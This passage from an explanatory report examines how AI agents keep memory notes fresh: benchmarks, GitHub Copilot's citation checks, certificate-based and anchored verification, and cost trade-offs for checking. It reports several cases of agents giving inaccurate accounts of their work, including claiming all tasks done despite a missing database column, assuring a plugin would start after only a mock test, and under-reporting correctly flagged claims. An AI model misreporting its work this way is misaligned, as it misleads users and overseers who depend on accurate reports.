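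Zhou and colleagues also found that models do better with original text than with summaries. In one system, LightMem, they stored either the user's exact words or a summary of each session. On the LoCoMo conversations, answers based on the exact words scored 38.9 for overlap with the correct answers, and those based on summaries scored 15.6. Lightly compressed text scored 38.6 on LoCoMo, but on LongMemEval it produced the exact answer only 10.7% of the time, compared with 26% for the full text.

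Their evidence on how to maintain a memory is weaker. Making another system, MemoryOS, stricter about merging similar entries raised its score from 23.2 to 23.5, too small a difference to mean much. Waiting longer before storing new information lowered the score to 20.6.

The systems' running times differed far more. Zep and Cognee, which maintain large networks of linked facts, had combined quality scores above 84 out of 100, but took 155 and 117 seconds per question, including the time to build the memory. MemTree, which updates only the branch that a new fact touches, scored 63.5 and took 16 seconds. LightMem scored 48.3 and took under 4 seconds. Changing a few entries at a time is therefore much faster than reorganising everything, though the faster systems also gave worse answers.

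The calligraphy business deleted its journals only from what its agents load at the start, and kept the complete record elsewhere. This is compatible with the benchmark's finding that full text works best, because that finding is about what a memory should store and search. An agent can follow both by keeping everything in an archive and loading only a short file of pointers, reasons and unfinished plans. However, the benchmark tested mostly conversations and did not include a service like the business's, where the facts can change without anybody mentioning it.

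klava-ru already works roughly this way. It writes daily logs that it never edits, and every few days a scheduled job moves whatever has proved important into a short file that it loads each time. It has a clear reason to add something to that file but none to take anything out. It suspects that a good share of what it loads describes replaced hardware and finished projects, and the only way it knows to find out is to reread everything and ask.

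## How can an agent check a note before acting, and when is it worth the cost?

Even a carefully written note can be out of date the next day if a colleague moves the nightly job. The remaining safeguard is a read-time check, in which the agent compares the note with its source of record just before using it. The agent has to look in the right place, and the check takes time and costs money.

### What does the check have to look at?

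On Thursday, the shop's agent could have checked its note by opening the schedule file in the repository. The file specifies a run at 02:00, so the note would have passed. Different claims need different sources:

| Claim in the note | Source of record | What does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The code for the report exists | The repository, on the current branch | A summary of an earlier session |
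| Version 1.1 is live | The commit (saved version of the code) deployed on the server | The newest commit in the repository |
| The nightly job runs | The scheduler's record of the last run | The schedule file |
| The report shows today's prices | Today's report, next to the supplier's prices | A run without errors |
| The manager postponed the alerts | The manager's message | An agent's account of the decision |

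Code can exist for months before anybody deploys it, and some is never deployed. In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent reviewed the checklist and the code, ran some checks, and reported that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column called `extra_ips`. One query to the running database would have revealed the missing column, which the agent could not have discovered by reading the code.

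*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in which an agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real one, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The paper suggests reporting only what the test established: "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." An agent that read this sentence in a note in a later session would know that nobody had tried the plugin with a real client.

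A practitioner's guide, *Memory Architecture*, gives similar rules for notes. The agent should open any file a note mentions, search the current code for any function it names, and query the live system once before acting on a port number or a container. For a note that "we decided" something, the guide recommends looking for the change in version control. Version control can confirm that somebody made the change, but not that the user wanted it, so this check would not have exposed the decision that Ward's agents wrongly credited to him.

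An agent can also check a claim before saving it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the model that maintains the notes read-only tools and instructs it to test doubtful entries against the environment before creating or updating them. In the shop, this would have exposed the empty scheduler on Monday, but it would not have helped in May, when the job moved after the agent had saved a correct note.

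### How GitHub Copilot checks its notes

Copilot Memory, the store of notes shared by GitHub's coding agents, relies on read-time checks. GitHub describes the method in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*:

1. While working, an agent notices something that is likely to matter again. In GitHub's example, the version number of an API appears in three files and has to be the same in all of them.
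2. The agent saves the fact, the reason it matters, and citations to the exact lines in the three files.
3. When a new session starts, the software puts the repository's most recent notes into the prompt.
4. Before using a note, the agent reads the cited lines on the current branch.
5. If the code contradicts the note, or the cited lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to save a corrected version.
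6. If the citations hold up and the note is useful, the prompt encourages the agent to save it again, which gives it a new date.

Checking a fact is much easier than discovering it. In GitHub's tests, the few file reads needed to check a note caused no significant delay. GitHub had also considered running a separate service to tidy the notes in the background, but rejected it as complex and expensive. Some conflicts would still have needed sorting out when an agent used the notes.

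When GitHub announced the feature, it said that notes would also expire automatically after 28 days. According to the current documentation, the service deletes notes that go unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses one.

This works well for coding conventions, but it could preserve a false note about a deployed system. If the shop's agent had cited the schedule file for its note, each check could have renewed the note even though the scheduler was still empty. GitHub intends these notes for facts about a repository, such as conventions and build commands, and does not present the citations as evidence of what is running.

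GitHub tested the checks by planting false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that in every test case the agents followed the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the note, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. The test shows that agents can check notes this way when a prompt asks them to. But it was a fairly easy test, because the cited lines didn't support the claims. A false note would be harder to catch if it cited a real line that another file overrides.

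In an experiment with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Comments from Copilot's code reviewer received positive feedback 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. GitHub calls both differences highly statistically significant.

These figures are good evidence that the whole system helps, but they don't show how much the checks contribute. Measuring that would take a third group of agents with the same notes but no checking. Developers can also merge a change that later turns out to be wrong. And GitHub was testing its own product, which it has since switched on by default for individual subscribers.

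### Notes that carry their own test

A Copilot citation shows the agent where to look, and the model then judges whether the code supports the note. Ren and Zhang make the check more mechanical. In their system, Derivation-Certificate Memory (DCM), each note comes with a certificate, a list of read-only queries and the answers they gave when the agent wrote the note. Before the agent reuses the note, an ordinary program runs the queries again. If *C* is the certificate, *W* the current state of the world, *f*₁ to *f*ᵣ the queries and *v*₁ to *v*ᵣ the saved answers, then

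V(C, W) = 1 if fⱼ(W) = vⱼ for every j from 1 to r, and 0 otherwise

The agent reuses the note only if V = 1, so a single changed answer is enough to reject it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay back the friend whose phone number is 555-0142. The agent finds the number in the contacts app, looks up that contact's payment address, sends the money and saves the address. Later, somebody assigns the number to another person. With invented details, the certificate might look like this:

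| Query | Saved answer | Answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact has the number 555-0142? | Contact 31 | **Contact 58** |
| What is contact 31's payment address? | sam@example.com | sam@example.com |

The answer to the first query has changed, so V = 0 and the agent looks up the recipient again. If the agent had checked only the second query, the check would have passed and the agent would have paid Sam. A certificate has to cover every step that led to the answer, including steps that seem too obvious to repeat.

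For the shop's nightly job, the query could be `crontab -l` on `web1`, with 02:00 as the saved answer. After the move in May, the query would return 04:00, so the note would fail the check. The certificate would also have helped on Monday, because the agent would have had to run the query to save an answer and would have found no entry for the job.

Ren and Zhang tested the basic version, DCM-Core, on the 700 main tasks of StaleWorld. After the apps' records changed, DCM-Core succeeded in 70.6% of episodes, compared with 18.4% for the agent with ordinary notes and 68.9% for the agent with no notes. DCM-Core acted on the wrong target once, while the agent with ordinary notes did so 143 times.

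DCM-Core improved on having no memory by less than two percentage points. In the first episode after the change, it did slightly worse (0.657 against 0.701), then moved ahead once it had saved new notes. The larger benefit was lower cost. Each success after the change cost 2.3 cents with certificates and 3.5 cents without memory, because the program could return a checked answer without calling the language model.

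Across 4,615 reuses that passed the check, DCM-Core never accepted an outdated note, but 2,655 of those reuses took place in the world where nothing changed, so there was nothing outdated to accept. The first episode after the change is more informative, because 537 certificates had become invalid and the check rejected all of them. When Ren and Zhang changed only unrelated records, none of 3,271 checks failed, so the checks weren't oversensitive either.

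These results come from certificates that the researchers designed by hand for each kind of task, in databases that give exact answers. They had no certificates for another 87 tasks, so in a version called DCM-Auto the model wrote its own checks, producing usable ones for 54 of the tasks. In the first episode after the change, the checks rejected 34 of 37 outdated notes and missed the other three because the model had left out a condition. DCM-Auto succeeded in 55.9% of episodes after the change, practically the same as the agent without memory (55.2%), but at a lower cost per success.

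Ren and Zhang also compared certificates with simple expiry, using sequences of ten episodes with changes at irregular times. When notes expired after two, three or four episodes, the agent succeeded in at most 70.1% of the episodes that followed a relevant change. With a version of DCM that also shows the agent which answers have changed, it succeeded in 89.1%. A short expiry period wastes effort on notes that are still true, and a note can still become false before it expires, for example if the system changes the day after the note is written.

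### How can a check pass when the answer has changed?

Some certificates are incomplete on purpose. To confirm which song in a music library has the most plays, a program would have to read the play count of every song. DCM-Core's certificate instead contains the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. If these are unchanged, the note passes.

This check catches a new song, a deleted song, or a change among the top three. But if the song in tenth place suddenly becomes the most played, the list and the three saved counts stay the same, so the check accepts the old answer. Ren and Zhang built 18 cases of this kind, and the partial certificates missed all of them. Complete certificates caught all 18 but needed an average of 27.6 reads, compared with 8.8 for partial ones.

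The shop could make the same mistake with a note about its cheapest supplier. If the agent checks only the three suppliers that were cheapest last month, it will not notice that the fifth has halved its prices.

An agent can also fail to list something a claim depends on because it didn't notice the dependency. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) point out in *EA-Graph* that a change in the missing item then produces no signal, so the result looks the same as a successful check. They propose listing the claim's dependencies twice, independently, once from the source code and once from what the agent consulted when it verified the claim, and then comparing the lists.

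### Do anchored claims work better than ordinary notes?

Hsu and colleagues compared three kinds of record. In each of seven generated software projects, an agent maintained a TypeScript copy of a Python program. Each copy had 96 behaviours, such as calculating the price for a certain type of customer, and all of them were correct for the previous version of the Python program. A new version then replaced it, with no history of the changes. The new version changed about 18 values, swapped two steps in one calculation and removed three definitions.

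The agent could read the Python program but not run it, and had to decide which of its 96 earlier claims still held. In one condition it had a prose note for each behaviour, recording that somebody had checked it and where. In another it had anchored claims, each with a digital fingerprint of the exact values and logic the check used, and a tool that listed which fingerprints no longer matched. In the third it had no record.

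The table gives the median score for identifying the claims that no longer held. A score of 1 means the agent found all of them and raised no false alarms.

| Model | Anchored claims | Prose notes | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

For the smaller model, anchored claims worked better than prose notes or no notes in all seven projects, and prose notes were not detectably better than no notes. The prose notes were complete and true, but they did not contain the old values, so the agent had nothing to compare the new values with.

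Sonnet 5 mostly managed without help. It recovered the old values from its own TypeScript copy and compared them with the new Python program. Its results did not differ statistically significantly across the three conditions. Stronger models may therefore gain little from anchors when the old state can be reconstructed. But a scheduler usually keeps no copy of its earlier settings, so an agent may have only its own record to show what changed.

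How exact the anchors were also mattered. A check that flagged every behaviour whose source files had changed would have flagged between 81 and 91 of the 96, when only 14 to 18 were in doubt, so an agent would have had to redo nearly everything.

Hsu and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim: unaffected, affected and unprovable. In their example of the last, a table lists a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and a new version keeps the base rate but omits the VIP rate. The claim about the base rate is unaffected, but the claim about the VIP rate is unprovable because the agent has no way to find out the new value. The agent should report this and keep 0.80, the last verified value, instead of guessing a new one or deleting a working feature. No agent invented a missing value in any of the 42 sessions, although Haiku replaced one with an empty value in two of them.

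Agents sometimes responded badly even when the check gave the correct result. In one Haiku session, the tool listed exactly the right claims, but the agent convinced itself to drop most of them and reported only 22%. In another, the agent correctly identified all 17 doubtful behaviours, then rewrote the data file so badly that the program went from passing 520 of 576 tests to passing none.

An agent that checks its notes carefully can still go wrong if it mistakes an old copy for the source of record. In the experiment, the researchers had accidentally left compiled files from an even older version of the Python program in the projects. Two Sonnet sessions without anchors used these files as their baseline and reported changes that had happened long before. They got the two lowest scores among Sonnet's sessions with prose notes or no record. Two others found the files but realised they came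 from a different version and ignored them.

Hsu and colleagues ran each condition only once per project with each model, and they could not measure what the checks cost.

### Trust the note, check it or do the work again?

An agent with a note can use it as it is, check it first, or ignore it and find the answer again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the note is stale. A check costs 1, finding the answer again costs 10, and using a correct note costs nothing. The units could be cents or minutes. If acting on a stale note costs *L*, the average costs are:

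- Trusting the note: 0.1 × *L*
- Checking it, and redoing the work if it fails: 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2
- Always redoing the work: 10

Checking is far cheaper than redoing the work. Trusting is cheaper than checking only if an error costs less than 20. In general, with a probability *p* of staleness, a check costing *c* and a redo costing *s*, checking beats trusting when

L > s + c / p

| Chance that the note is stale | Average cost of checking | Checking beats trusting if an error costs more than |
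|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 110 |
| 10% | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 |

For the shop's nightly job, a check is one command, and skipping it on Thursday led the agent to rewrite a working query.

This calculation assumes that the check catches every stale note. If it catches only half of them, checking costs 1.5 + 0.05 × *L* on average, where *L* is the cost of an error. Checking is then better than trusting the note only when an error costs more than 30. Once an error costs more than 170, the agent does better to ignore the note and redo the work. So a check that misses some stale notes can be worth using for a playlist but not for a bank transfer, where an error can cost far more.

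Checking a note can also take as much work as finding the answer again. In a simulation by Ren and Zhang, checking answers that depended on one record, or on the top few in a ranking, took about half as much work as finding them again. Checking totals over many records saved nothing, because the program had to read every record anyway. An agent that needs last month's total sales might as well add them up again.

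A thorough check can be worth the time if the agent reuses the result many times. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) tested this with stored programs instead of notes. After an agent completed a task on a phone, a desktop computer or a website, the system turned the agent's clicks into a program that could repeat the task. Before each step, the program checked that the screen looked as expected and, if not, handed control back to the agent. On the website tasks, a successful replay was 8.5 to 13 times faster than doing the task from scratch.

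Those checks were not enough, because a program could go through every screen without completing its task. One filled in a contact form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared in the phone. PreAct therefore reset the device, ran each new program again and kept it only if the benchmark's scoring confirmed the result. This check took longer than the original task. With it, the agent solved an average of 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks the second time, while without it the agent solved 1.4 fewer, because faulty programs had accumulated. But as Li notes, this check repeats the action, so it is unsuitable for sending a message or charging a card. Deployed agents also have no benchmark to score their results.

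The saving disappears if an agent finds a stale note and doesn't correct it, because every later session has to rediscover the error. A February 2026 change to *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the code for OpenAI's Codex, adds instructions to weigh the risk that a fact has changed against the effort of checking it. The instructions also say that an agent that finds a stale detail should update `MEMORY.md` in the same turn, as well as giving the user the right answer.

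### The same note can need a check for one action and not another

How much harm an error does depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent saved sixty days ago. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address may be more trouble than losing the parcel. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the item if it can't. The note's age, source and recorded confidence are the same in both cases, so no score based on the note alone can distinguish them.

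The paper also shows why more checking isn't always the answer when the stakes are very high. Suppose a note has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check gives the right result 90% of the time. If the check confirms the note, the remaining chance of an error is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1.2%

If declining to act means a loss of 10, going ahead after a successful check makes sense only when an error would mean a loss of less than about 820. Above that, the agent should decline even if the check confirms the note, so unless a better check is available, it should decline without checking.

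Wang and colleagues built a program called AMV-Guard that runs after an agent chooses an action but before it acts. The program lists the facts that the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does next. In one experiment, they kept the action and the notes the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. In the high-loss cases, it never let a harmful action through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let one through 64.2% of the time.

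In simulated phone tasks, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a version with a fixed plan for checking, and neither let a harmful action through. But AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases, and the fixed plan in 39%. Many of the test cases were deliberately difficult, and an agent that always went ahead would have done harm in two thirds of them. Checking everything cost more than either method and still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases, probably partly because the tests included facts that nobody could check and checks that gave wrong answers.

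Wang and colleagues got weaker results when they moved the central part of the program to AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that StaleWorld is also built on. There, the transferred part reduced the cost of checking by 21.3% compared with the fixed plan, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (28% against 30.5%), and 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action. An agent that never checked anything completed 35.5% of the tasks but did harm in 19% of cases.

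Somebody also has to specify how bad each kind of error would be. The researchers could measure the losses in their simulations, but a shop would have to decide for itself how much worse it is to charge a customer twice than to send out yesterday's prices. And AMV-Guard can check only the facts it has listed. If a price update depends on which server holds the database, but that fact isn't listed, AMV-Guard will not check it.

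### What do agents check when they can't check everything?

An agent with hundreds of notes has to choose which to check, and it may choose badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models six one-line notes about a business whose results were getting worse, and let them look up the source records behind only two before deciding what to do. According to one note, a discount had driven customers away and the business must not repeat it. That ban had been withdrawn in a newer record, which a model would see if it looked up the note's source. A competitor then cut its prices, which made a discount the tempting response.

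In the main run, with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents looked up the ban in about 20% of cases. When Nakayashiki replaced both the ban and the bad result with neutral statements, the agents looked up the same note 67% of the time. The firmer wording of the original may have made the matter look settled.

As a result, 77.3% of decisions followed the outdated ban. The agents could use the correction when they saw it, since all 32 that had looked up the record made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that hadn't. When Nakayashiki kept the limit of two records but replaced one of the agent's choices with the record behind the ban, decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern, though some checked the ban far more often than others.

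The neglect depended on how scarce the checks were:

| Records the agent could look up | Looked up the ban | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With one or two checks, the agents found the correction less often than they would have by choosing at random. They did better than chance with four, so they were putting the ban low on the list rather than avoiding it altogether.

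An agent with a note like "API X failed" already avoids the call that would disprove it. These results suggest that the agent may not look up the note's source either, which could make the note even more persistent.

Showing the agents the date of the latest record behind each note did not make them noticeably more likely to check the ban. The dates showed that three of the six sources had changed, but not which change mattered. Nakayashiki got much better results by telling the agents to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition on one of the actions they were considering. In a set of notes with three such limits, one of them stale, decisions consistent with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Telling the agents to prefer the oldest notes changed nothing.

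The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, because the stale note was also the one that ruled out the tempting action. The same instruction could mislead the shop's agent on Thursday. The note "Nightly job runs at 02:00" is neither a limit nor a prohibition, so an agent allowed two checks might use both on rules that were still in force, and then rewrite the query without checking that note.
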